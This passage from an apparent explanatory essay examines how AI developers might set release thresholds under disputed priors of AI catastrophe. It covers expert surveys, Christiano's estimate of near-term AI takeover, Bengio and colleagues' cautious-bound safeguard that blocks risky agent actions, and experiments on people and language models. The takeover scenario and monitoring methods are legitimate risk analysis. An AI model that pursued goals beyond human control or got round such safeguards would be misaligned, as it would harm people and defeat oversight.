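*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

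The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar divide in a 2022 tournament. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. Months of debate did not close the gap. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a second attempt, in which concerned and sceptical forecasters started about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe. They expected that learning the answer to one of their best short-term test questions would narrow that gap by only about one point.

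The institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that asked the panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of all people within five years. The experts gave one answer for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and another for a world where, by 2030, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

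| Group | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no time limit | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people killed by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people killed by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |

The two figures from 2026 are each conditional on a scenario, so neither is an overall prior. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored any scenarios in between, would get an overall prior of 6%.

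Individual estimates diverge further. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists probabilities of "doom" from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists, and notes that people define "doom" differently.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, is among those most worried about the near future. In a lecture in Toronto that November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursue goals, are in charge and can't be stopped by anyone (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). On a podcast a week later, speaking as a private citizen, he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover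 risk next year at about 10%*).

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out an opposing view the same month in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. Their argument affects error costs as well as the prior, because the greater resilience they want for society would reduce the harm done by a dangerous model that gets through, which would lower L.

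### What a survey can show about a prior

Survey respondents may be unusual. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event averaged 50.5% on a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Much of the difference from the 2023 result is probably because people who go to such events are already worried, although the wording, answer format and date also differed.

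Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited in 2023 took part, which raises the same suspicion. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, argues in its *FAQ* that worried researchers did not produce the result. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not drive the median, but it doesn't show what the other 85% of those invited think.

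The wording of a question also affects the answers. AI Impacts asked its question in several versions, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. Members of the public seem far more sensitive to wording. The organisers of the 2022 tournament got a median of 5% from them with one phrasing and one in 15 million with another. The Forecasting Research Institute also had to correct early results from the panel described in its *Introducing LEAP*, because it had presented panellists' predictions of each other's answers as probabilities of the events.

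Close agreement between respondents would not show that they were right. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations, and Kauk thinks it plausible that the models reflect an average of what people have written. A developer who counted the models' answers as 241 further opinions would be treating correlated evidence as independent.

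No one can yet check these forecasts against outcomes. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure such as 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it, and a critic quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) calls such estimates a "gut feeling". Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for tests of AI research ability was mostly accurate, and three quarters of the same forecasters gave advanced AI more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome. Accuracy in predicting next year's test scores doesn't answer the criticism, because predicting long-term outcomes is a very different task. AI Impacts accepts that its respondents' answers are rough estimates, but replies that every policy, whether to rush a technology or to regulate it, already depends on a guess about the future.

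The larger problem for the developer is that respondents estimate the chance that AI will ever cause a catastrophe, whereas the developer has to judge one model. If there is a 5% chance that one of the next hundred models will cause a catastrophe, and each is equally likely to do so independently of the others, the prior for any one of them is only about 0.05%. Respondents also allow for the precautions they expect people to take, including holding back dangerous models. Their estimates already include public evidence. Christiano cited the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had recently produced, so a developer who borrowed his estimate could not count those results again.

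Answers to policy questions reveal even less about the prior. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey covered by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A researcher with a prior of 1% could hold that view if they thought a miss was more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Conversely, RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorted the concerns named by nearly 4,000 researchers and found that most of the researchers were not preoccupied with apocalyptic outcomes, but someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still name a more immediate problem first.

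### How much the dispute changes the decision

Suppose three experts agree on what "dangerous" means and give the developer's new model a 0.1%, a 1% and a 10% chance of being dangerous. L is 100, and the developer has a test with normally distributed scores and a d′ of 2. The formula for the best cut-off gives:

| Prior | β | Cut-off | False-alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.99 | 2.15 | 1.6% | 44% |
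| 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 16% | 84% |
| 10% | 0.09 | −0.20 | 58% | 99% |

The developer would release more than half of all dangerous models if it used the lowest prior, and would hold back more than half of all safe ones if it used the highest.

All three experts would hold the model back if it scored above 2.15 and release it if it scored below −0.20. About 56% of safe models and 55% of dangerous ones score in between, where the decision depends on which expert the developer believes.

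Better evidence would shrink that middle region. With a d′ of 4, only 7% to 8% of models in either group would have scores on which the experts disagreed. Improving the test may therefore help the developer more than continuing to argue about the prior.

### Averaging the priors

The developer could average the three estimates in more than one way. Their arithmetic average is 3.7%. The geometric average of the odds, which is the cube root of the three odds multiplied together, is 1 to 96, or a 1.03% probability of danger. The first average leads to a false-alarm rate of 37% and the second to a rate of 16%.

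The arithmetic average is correct if the developer thinks that one of the three experts has the right prior and that each is equally likely to be right. For any fixed cut-off, expected cost is a linear function of the prior, so the average of the three expected costs equals the expected cost at the average prior. The same cut-off therefore minimises both.

An advantage of the geometric average is that it gives the same result whether the experts update before or after the developer combines their views. If a test alarm has a likelihood ratio of 4, the arithmetic average gives 11.7% when each expert updates first and 13.3% when the developer averages first. The geometric average gives 4.0% either way. A defender of the arithmetic average can reply that the alarm is also evidence about the experts. The expert with the 10% prior thought an alarm more likely than the others did, and so deserves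 more weight after it. With the weights adjusted in this way, the arithmetic average gives 13.3% in either order.

The geometric average is sensitive to very low estimates, and the arithmetic average to very high ones. If the most sceptical expert changed their estimate from one in a thousand to one in a million, the arithmetic average would hardly change, but the geometric average would fall to 0.10% and the false-alarm rate to under 2%. A single answer of zero would make the geometric average zero, and some researchers in the 2023 survey did answer zero. If the most worried expert instead changed their estimate from 10% to 70%, the arithmetic average would rise from 3.7% to 24%, but the geometric average only to 2.8%.

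Reporting the median avoids both problems, but it doesn't reflect how far the other answers lie from the middle. In the 2023 survey the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. If the developer used the median as the prior for its model, the false-alarm rate would be 43%, compared with 68% if it used the mean.

### Minimising the worst expected cost

Some rules don't require the developer to choose or combine priors. MIT's lecture notes *Deciding Between Two Simple Hypotheses* (2015) suggest a minimax rule, which picks the threshold that minimises the larger of two values, the expected cost if the case is safe and the expected cost if it is dangerous.

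Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss 100, and let correct decisions cost nothing. For a given cut-off, the expected cost is

100π × miss rate + (1−π) × false-alarm rate.

As π rises from 0 to 1, this moves in a straight line from the false-alarm rate to 100 times the miss rate, so its highest value is at one of the two ends. Lowering the cut-off raises the first end and lowers the second. The worst case is therefore as mild as possible when the two are equal:

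false-alarm rate = 100 × miss rate.

With a d′ of 2, this happens at a cut-off of −0.47. The false-alarm rate is then 68% and the miss rate 0.68%, and the expected cost is 0.68 whatever the prior is. The likelihood ratio at that cut-off is 0.053, which is the β for a prior of about 16%.

Even with the best cut-off, error costs are highest at that prior, which is about 16%. If danger is rarer, the developer can release most models with few misses, and if it is more common, the developer can hold back nearly all of them with few false alarms. A developer who prepares for the worst case therefore acts as if the true prior were 16%.

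This protection greatly increases the expected cost if the sceptic is right. At a true prior of 0.1%, the minimax rule has an expected cost of 0.68, compared with 0.07 for the best cut-off. Even ignoring the test and releasing every model would have an expected cost of only 0.10.

Unlike the ordinary threshold, the minimax rule depends on losses that no decision can prevent. Suppose a dangerous model does some damage inside the company before anyone tests it, and this damage is worse than a false alarm. A dangerous model is then the worse case whatever the developer decides. A developer following the minimax rule therefore minimizes only the loss from dangerous models, which means holding back every model, even one with an excellent test result.

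### Minimising the worst regret

Regret is a rule's expected cost minus that of the best rule for the true prior. Damage that no decision can avert appears in both terms and cancels. If the prior could be anything from 0 to 100%, the rule that minimises the greatest regret is the minimax rule when correct decisions cost nothing. At either extreme, someone who knew the prior would never make an error, so all of the expected cost is regret.

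Minimising the worst expected cost and minimising the worst regret give different cut-offs once people agree on a narrower range for the prior. Suppose the three experts accept that the prior is between 0.1% and 10%. The least favourable prior, 16%, is now out of range, so the highest expected cost is at 10%, and minimising it means adopting the most worried expert's prior. Minimising the worst regret balances the loss from being too cautious if the prior is 0.1% against the loss from being too lax if it is 10%. That gives a cut-off of 0.47, which is the best one for a prior of about 2.8%.

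The last three columns of the table give the expected cost if each expert is right:

| Rule | Acts like a prior of | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | If 0.1% | If 1% | If 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric average | 1.0% | 16% | 85% | 0.18 | 0.32 | 1.69 |
| Least regret, 0.1% to 10% | 2.8% | 32% | 94% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Arithmetic average | 3.7% | 37% | 95% | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Worst cost, 0.1% to 10% | 10% | 58% | 99% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
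| Worst cost, any prior | 16% | 68% | 99% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Best possible | The true prior | | | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

If the most worried expert is right, the geometric average has a cost of 1.69, nearly twice the 0.90 cost of holding back every model without testing. The least-regret rule and the arithmetic average give similar results here, but that is a coincidence of these three priors.

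None of these rules suits the screening company, because it can measure its base rate. If it assumed a prior of 16% when only one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, it would needlessly flag well over half of its million conversations a day.

### Finding where the prior does not matter

Before choosing a rule, the developer can check whether the dispute affects the decision, most simply by working backwards from the result. A score of 1.5 has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. With L at 100, holding the model back has the lower expected loss if the prior is above 0.37%, so the developer only needs to ask whether the prior is higher or lower than that.

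*From Pre-test and Post-test Probabilities to Medical Decision Making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) similarly reverses the rule for doctors who can estimate a probability but can't put numbers on the harm from each error. Treatment is justified only when L exceeds the odds against disease. Their example is a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, who has about a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics are worthwhile only if failing to treat her would be at least 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. A doctor may be able to judge whether it would be without putting a number on either harm.

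When there are several tests to choose from, Foster Provost and Tom Fawcett's ROC convex hull shows which of them could be best for some prior. One marks each test as a point on the ROC graph, adds the corners for flagging nothing and flagging everything, and stretches a string over the top of the points. A test below the string is never the best choice, whatever the prior and the costs. Suppose the developer has three tests:

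| Test | False-alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4% | 50% |
| Middling | 20% | 65% |
| Lenient | 40% | 95% |

The string runs straight from the strict test to the lenient one, above the middling test. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the string's height is 70%, and the developer could reach that point by choosing at random between the strict and lenient tests. The experts can therefore discard the middling test without discussing priors.

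The slopes of the string show when each remaining option is best, because a test is best when β lies between the slopes on either side of it. With L at 100, the result is:

| Prior | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.08% | Release without testing |
| 0.08% to 0.8% | Strict test |
| 0.8% to 10.7% | Lenient test |
| Above 10.7% | Hold back without testing |

The experts with priors of 1% and 10% should choose the same test, even though their priors differ tenfold. The expert with the 0.1% prior should prefer the strict test.

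Cost curves, which Chris Drummond and Robert Holte developed, contain the same information in a form that shows how much a wrong choice would cost. The horizontal axis combines the prior and the cost ratio into one number,

πL / (πL + 1 − π),

and the vertical axis shows expected cost on a scale from 0 to 1. Each test is a straight line from its false-alarm rate on the left to its miss rate on the right. The lowest line at any point is the best test there, and the vertical gap to another line is the price of using that one instead. The three experts' priors lie at 0.09, 0.50 and 0.92, almost the full width of the graph. The strict and lenient tests cross at 0.44. An expert near the crossing can accept either test, since the gap there is small.

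Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin's decision curves, from 2006, are common in medicine. They fix the base rate and vary the costs. For each probability threshold, which corresponds to one value of L, the curve shows the net benefit:

π × hit rate − (1−π) × false-alarm rate / L.

A doctor can compare this with the net benefit of treating everyone or no one. The method was designed for a known base rate, so a developer with a disputed prior has to draw a separate set of curves for each proposed prior. The lenient test is best for any L between 79 and 1,188 if the prior is 1%, and for any L between 7 and 108 if it is 10%. Both experts should therefore choose it if L is between 79 and 108. This range is narrow, so a modest change in the estimated costs would end their agreement at L = 100.

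### Bengio and colleagues' cautious bound

Experts often disagree about a prior because they have different theories of how AI systems behave. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a safeguard that takes several such theories into account. It estimates how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

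An ordinary Bayesian would average the estimates, weighting each theory by its probability. Bengio and colleagues worry that this average could be far too low if the true theory happens to be a pessimistic one with little weight. In simplified form, their method discards the theories that the evidence has made very improbable and uses the highest probability of harm given by any that remain. The table gives an invented example:

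| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm under it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 90% | 0.01% |
| Intermediate | 9.9% | 2% |
| Pessimistic | 0.1% | 60% |

The average probability of harm is about 0.27%. With L at 100, the threshold is about 1%, so a safeguard that used the average would allow the action. A safeguard that used the cautious bound would block it. The bound is 2% if the safeguard discards theories with a probability below 0.5%, and 60% if it discards only those below 0.05%.

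The method has a mathematical guarantee because evidence is unlikely ever to make a true theory look very improbable. The chance that the true theory's probability will ever fall below a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ. For example, if it starts at 10%, there is at least a 95% chance that it will never fall below 0.5%. In that case, a safeguard that considers every theory with a probability of at least 0.5% will include the true one, and the safeguard's bound will be at least as high as the true probability of harm. The guarantee holds even if the observations depend on each other. For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues also derive a less cautious version, which becomes reliable only after enough data. It multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of harm under that theory and selects the theory with the highest product.

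The guarantee fails if the true theory is missing from the list, or if its starting probability is lower than the safeguard's designers assumed. The method can also block many harmless actions. Evidence should gradually rule out theories that are too pessimistic, but this may be slow if they differ from the others only about rare disasters. Long periods without an accident, like clean safety tests, hardly distinguish a very small risk from none.

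In 2025, Bengio and colleagues included this kind of safeguard in a larger proposal called Scientist AI. They want to build a system that explains observations and estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own, so that it can check the actions of AI agents without being another agent that needs checking.

### Does a robust rule only move the dispute?

A critic can object that people who disagree about a prior will also disagree about the range. Under the worst-cost rule, a range that ends at 10% leads to a false-alarm rate of 58%, and one that ends at 1% leads to 16%, which are the same rates that the experts with those two priors already wanted. Bengio's bound has the same weakness, since it rose from 2% to 60% when the cut-off for discarding theories changed.

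Defenders can point out that much of the range often makes no difference. Under the worst-cost rule, the bottom of the range has no effect if the range reaches 10%, and extending the top has no effect once the range includes 16%. Under the least-regret rule, lowering the bottom from 0.1% to one in a million would change the false-alarm rate only from 32% to 30%. The top matters much more, because raising it from 10% to 50% would increase the false-alarm rate from 32% to 58%. The experts therefore need to agree only on how high a prior can reasonably be. That is easier than agreeing on which prior is right, but it is also where Christiano and his critics are furthest apart.

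Allowing every prior from 0 to 100% means people don't have to agree on a range, but they still have to agree on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss were 1,000 times as bad, the minimax rule would hold back 87% of safe models instead of 68%, and with unbounded losses it would hold back all of them. A sceptic who puts the prior at 0.1% also has little reason to accept a rule that sets the threshold as if it were 16%.

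A more practical defence is for the experts to agree on a range before the developer tests the model, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards to get the decision they want. The developer can then publish the prior at which its decision would change. To release a model that scored 1.5, it would have to defend a prior below 0.37%, and an outsider who disagreed would know which number to dispute.

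## Experiments on how people and language models set thresholds

Psychologists test whether people follow the threshold rule by giving them a base rate, some evidence and a set of payoffs, then comparing their choices with the calculated optimum. Researchers have recently begun to test language models in much the same way.

### Neglecting the base rate

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, asked 553 American primary care practitioners how likely a person is to have a disease after testing positive for it. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test never misses a case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The correct answer is about 2%, but the median answer was 95%. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports the same answer to a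 similar question from 414 family doctors in Istanbul.

More people solve such problems when the numbers are given as counts of cases, called natural frequencies. For example, of 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive, and about 50 healthy people also test positive, so the answer is one in 51. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which this format raised the share of correct answers from 4% to 24%. The share rose from 7% to 45% among the medical students in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, and from 20% to 39% among the managers in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*. Drawing the counts as a branching tree helps further. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 42%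 of answers were correct when participants read the counts as text and 60% when they saw them in a tree.

Even so, most people in the meta-analysis failed to solve problems presented in natural frequencies. Weber and colleagues found that many of their own participants converted the counts back into probabilities, which made the problems hard again.

### Moving the threshold too little

Participants in perception experiments judge what they see, so they don't have to do the arithmetic. For *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (2026), Zheng, Xue and colleagues recruited 319 people to judge which of two briefly shown squares contained more dots. On some trials, participants read that one side was three times as likely to be correct. On others, a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one. In both cases, participants should choose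 the other side only if the likelihood ratio in its favour is above 3, so the best cut-off lies ln(3)/d′ from the midpoint.

Participants moved their cut-offs in the right direction but not far enough. The table gives the median distances from the midpoint, in standard deviations, when the message favoured the left side:

| Message | Actual cut-off | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, shown before the dots | 0.58 | 0.76 |
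| Base rate, shown after the dots | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Payoff, shown before the dots | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Payoff, shown after the dots | 0.30 | 0.73 |

When the message came first, participants acted roughly as if the threefold difference in base rates were 2.3-fold and the threefold difference in payoffs only 1.35-fold. With a d′ of 1.6, using a cut-off of 0.19 instead of 0.69 loses only about 3% of the expected points. The loss could be much greater at extreme cost ratios. If people shrank a cost ratio of 1,000 in the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, they would treat it as about 7, though nobody in this experiment faced a ratio above 3.

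People's cut-offs fall further short of the optimum when the evidence is weaker, because the best cut-off moves further from neutral as d′ falls and people don't move theirs enough to match. In *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, this shortfall grew as image contrast decreased.

People also find it hard to ignore evidence that is nearly worthless. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes memory tests in which participants had little or nothing to remember and one kind of error had serious consequences. They could have avoided that error by nearly always giving the safer answer. In one experiment they still made the error at least 25% of the time on average, even though they received a reprimand after each mistake.

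### Missing rare targets

People who search images for a target miss it more often when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of searches for rare and common targets from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one. Their threshold rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not measurably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

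A higher threshold is not in itself a mistake, since the optimal rule also demands more evidence when danger is rare. Suppose Wolfe's participants had made false alarms as often as misses when half the images contained a target. Their d′ would have been about 3. If both errors were equally costly, they should then have missed 53% of the rare targets, more than they did. A miss rate of 30% would be best if a miss were about six times as bad as a false alarm. It is far too high for an airport screener looking for bombs. (This calculation ignores people who miss a target because they stop searching too soon.)

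Training does not remove the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an attempt to counter it with seven changes to the task. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets. This also increased false alarms, as one would expect if it lowered the threshold.

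Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shift was about one standard deviation larger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, such feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Laboratory studies may therefore overstate this shift for workers who seldom learn whether they missed anything, which would probably include the screening company's reviewers.

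Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment with 60 people. If they are right, keeping reviewers attentive will help more than asking them to flag cases on weaker evidence.

### Frequent false alarms and adjustable thresholds

In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues in which users responded more slowly and less often when an alarm had low precision, meaning that a large share of its alerts were false. Responding less can be a mistake even when nearly every alert is false, if missing a real danger is much worse than responding to a false alarm.

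One possible remedy is to let users set the alarm's threshold themselves. In a 1998 experiment by Lehto and colleagues, people who did so performed almost as well as people whose system set the best threshold automatically. However, the people who set their own threshold moved it in the wrong direction about 30% of the time.

Botzer and colleagues tested what information would help. They had 72 engineering students run a simulated factory in which an alarm flagged possibly faulty products. The students knew that either 15% or 85% of products were faulty, and that one kind of error cost 120 points and the other 50. They chose the alarm's threshold, then used the alarm to decide whether to make each product. The groups differed in what they saw while choosing:

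| Information about each possible threshold | Average loss per product |
|---|---|
| None | 11.75 |
| Hit rate and false-alarm rate | 9.87 |
| Precision, and the share of all-clears that were correct | 8.67 |

The three groups ranked in the same order in a second experiment with 57 students. Students who saw the precision adjusted almost optimally to changes in the fault rate, but no group adjusted enough to changes in the costs. Swapping the two error costs should have changed β by a factor of 5.8, but across all the groups in the first experiment, β changed by a factor of only about 1.6.

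The students seemed to aim for about a 95% probability of one kind of correct result and at least 80% for the other, whatever the errors cost. That habit would be harmful when dangerous cases are rare. For example, if the screening company's staff raised the detector's threshold until 80% of its alarms were correct, they would miss nearly four fifths of the dangerous conversations.

### Small stakes and announced base rates

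Botzer's students could win at most about $7, but a much larger prize did not significantly improve performance on base-rate problems when Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested 1,236 students in Nairobi for *Cognitive Biases*. Some of these students could earn $130 for correct answers, which was more than a month's income and a hundred times the standard prize. They took about 40% longer to answer than students offered the standard prize. Critics often suggest that people would reason better with more at stake, and a panel of 68 researchers had predicted that the larger prize would improve performance by an average of 25% across all the tasks.

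Low effort is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of base-rate neglect. But offering people a prize for calculating a probability doesn't show how they would weigh an error that could kill people. In Zheng's and Botzer's experiments, one error cost at most six times as much as the other, so the results provide little evidence about cost ratios in the thousands.

Experimenters also usually announce the base rate. Zheng's participants believed that one side was three times as likely to be correct, when it was about twice as likely. They received no feedback on their answers, and their cut-offs were the same in both halves of the experiment. Given the true base rate, the best cut-off was a little under 0.5, so the shift to 0.58 was slightly too large instead of too small.

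Outside the laboratory, estimating the base rate can be the larger problem. Morgan and colleagues also described patients to practitioners without giving the probability of disease. For a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or particular risk factors, the practitioners' median estimate of the chance of breast cancer before any test was 5%, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% in published research. They sometimes used test results accurately. The typical change in their estimates after a urine culture implied a likelihood ratio of 9, which was correct, but for an exercise test of the heart it implied 21, when the correct ratio was between 2 and 3. Morgan and colleagues attributed most of the overall error to the starting estimates, and this kind of error can't appear in an experiment that tells participants the base rate.

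### Thresholds inferred from physicians' choices

Researchers can infer doctors' thresholds from their decisions instead of asking them about costs. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015) did this in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*. They showed 200 American and Swiss clinicians descriptions of patients and randomly varied the probability of disease. The clinicians chose whether to rule the disease out, order tests or treat the disease as confirmed. For suspected acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, the treatment threshold was 76% for the Americans and 58% for the Swiss.

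If 76% were a single threshold, it would imply that needless treatment is three times as bad as failing to treat a heart attack. But these doctors could also order tests, so 76% is only the point at which they would stop testing. Under the formulas for a perfect test, one minus the upper limit of the testing range, divided by the lower limit, equals the cost ratio:

| Disease and country | Test above | Treat above | Implied cost ratio |
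|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary syndrome, US | 3.8% | 76% | 6 |
| Coronary syndrome, Switzerland | 0.7% | 58% | 60 |
| Influenza, US | 4.5% | 55% | 10 |
| Influenza, Switzerland | 32% | 68% | 1 |

These ratios are rough, because real tests are sometimes wrong and the difference between the two countries' testing thresholds for coronary syndrome may be due to chance. But they show that the Swiss doctors' lower treatment threshold is compatible with a much greater fear of missing a heart attack.

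The American range is close to the calculated optimum for a test that catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. With a cost ratio of 4, such a test is worth using when the probability of disease is between 3% and 69%. The exercise test appears to be weaker than this in the published research that Morgan and colleagues used. At that accuracy, the calculated range ends at about 32%, so a doctor who relied on the test up to 76% would be testing too many patients. Ebell and colleagues suggest that differences between the health systems may explain the gap between the countries.

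Doctors in the same country also disagree. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, used 28 emergency physicians' decisions about injured patients to calculate the benefit-to-harm ratio that each physician's threshold implied. The middle 90% of these ratios ranged from 16 to 45. If the ratio should reflect the patient's interests, it should not depend on which doctor treats the patient.

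### Language models as deciders

Researchers can ask a language model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, so that neither answer influences the other. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models this way on 200 cases from 20 datasets. One case asked whether a struggling student would drop out. Needless support cost 100 and failing to help a student who dropped out cost 1,000, so the model should offer support if the probability of dropping out is above 9%.

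Each model first estimated the probability from the evidence alone. It then saw the same evidence with the costs, and gave both a probability and a decision. When the models answered without reasoning in writing, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer, compared with half if they had decided by tossing a coin. Their probabilities also changed once they saw the costs, by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points after allowing for random variation. Costs are not evidence about whether a student will drop out, so they should have affected only the decision.

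Written reasoning reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three of the models. Yamin and colleagues then trained all six on examples that paired each model's own original probability with the decision it implied. The results depended on whether the models had seen similar problems:

- Models that answered directly contradicted themselves less often in every comparison. But when the costs came in a form that the training had left out, such as a bet or an insurance contract, 16% to 43% of decisions were still inconsistent.
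- Three models trained to reason in writing made inconsistent decisions in under 2% of cases with familiar forms. With unfamiliar forms, three of the six did worse than the same models had done before training.
- After training, the direct answers changed the original probability by only 2 to 12 points.

Training also taught the models to notice when a problem could not be solved because the researchers had left out one or both of the costs needed to set a threshold. Across problems with and without missing costs, the untrained models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, 11% to 43% of the time when they answered directly. Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%. However, these tests measure only consistency, so a model that always acted on its probability estimates would get a perfect score even if those estimates were badly wrong.

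Larger models are also unreliable when they describe their own costs. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including two settings of GPT-5, medical cases that they could diagnose or defer. The costs the models reported using predicted 24% to 60% of their decisions. Costs inferred from the decisions predicted 61% to 82%, although they had the advantage of being fitted to those same decisions. A company that wants to know a model's cost ratio should therefore infer it from the model's choices instead of asking the model.

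Telling a model which cost ratio to use works better, but not always. In an earlier test, ChatGPT Health sent only 48% of emergency patients and about 10% of other patients to an emergency department. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, 2026) could no longer test that version, so they used GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind it. When they told it that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50% without more unnecessary referrals. A strict threshold alone can't explain the original failures, because lowering it would normally have increased unnecessary referrals too.

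Yamin and colleagues tried ratios from 1:100 to 100:1 on 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The GPT and DeepSeek models followed the instructions closely when they reasoned first. Claude models moved their thresholds in the right direction but too little, especially at extreme ratios, much as people did in the dot experiment. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly moved their thresholds when they did not reason.

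Most of the models also gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so a model could follow the stated ratio exactly and still use the wrong cut-off. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital choose each model's cut-off using cases its own doctors have reviewed. The screening company could do the same, but it would first have to find enough dangerous conversations.

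## Benchmark tests of AI danger detectors

Developers test a danger detector on a benchmark, a collection of cases already labelled dangerous or safe. They usually divide the cases into three sets, training the detector on the first, choosing a cut-off on the second (the validation set) and applying that cut-off unchanged to the third (the test set). They need the third set because a cut-off tends to perform better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones.

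The developer draws the ROC curve by sorting the validation cases by score and lowering the cut-off past them one at a time. The curve moves up a step for each dangerous case passed and right a step for each safe one. The developer can then choose a cut-off by limiting the false-alarm rate, as Neyman and Pearson proposed. With 1,000 safe cases and a limit of 1%, the cut-off is the tenth-highest score among those cases. Alternatively, the developer can minimise a weighted sum of the false-alarm and miss rates by choosing the point where the curve's slope equals the weight on false alarms divided by the weight on misses.

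### Why a high AUROC can mislead

AUROC is the average hit rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. If the screening company can only accept false-alarm rates below 1%, 99% of that range corresponds to cut-offs it would never use.

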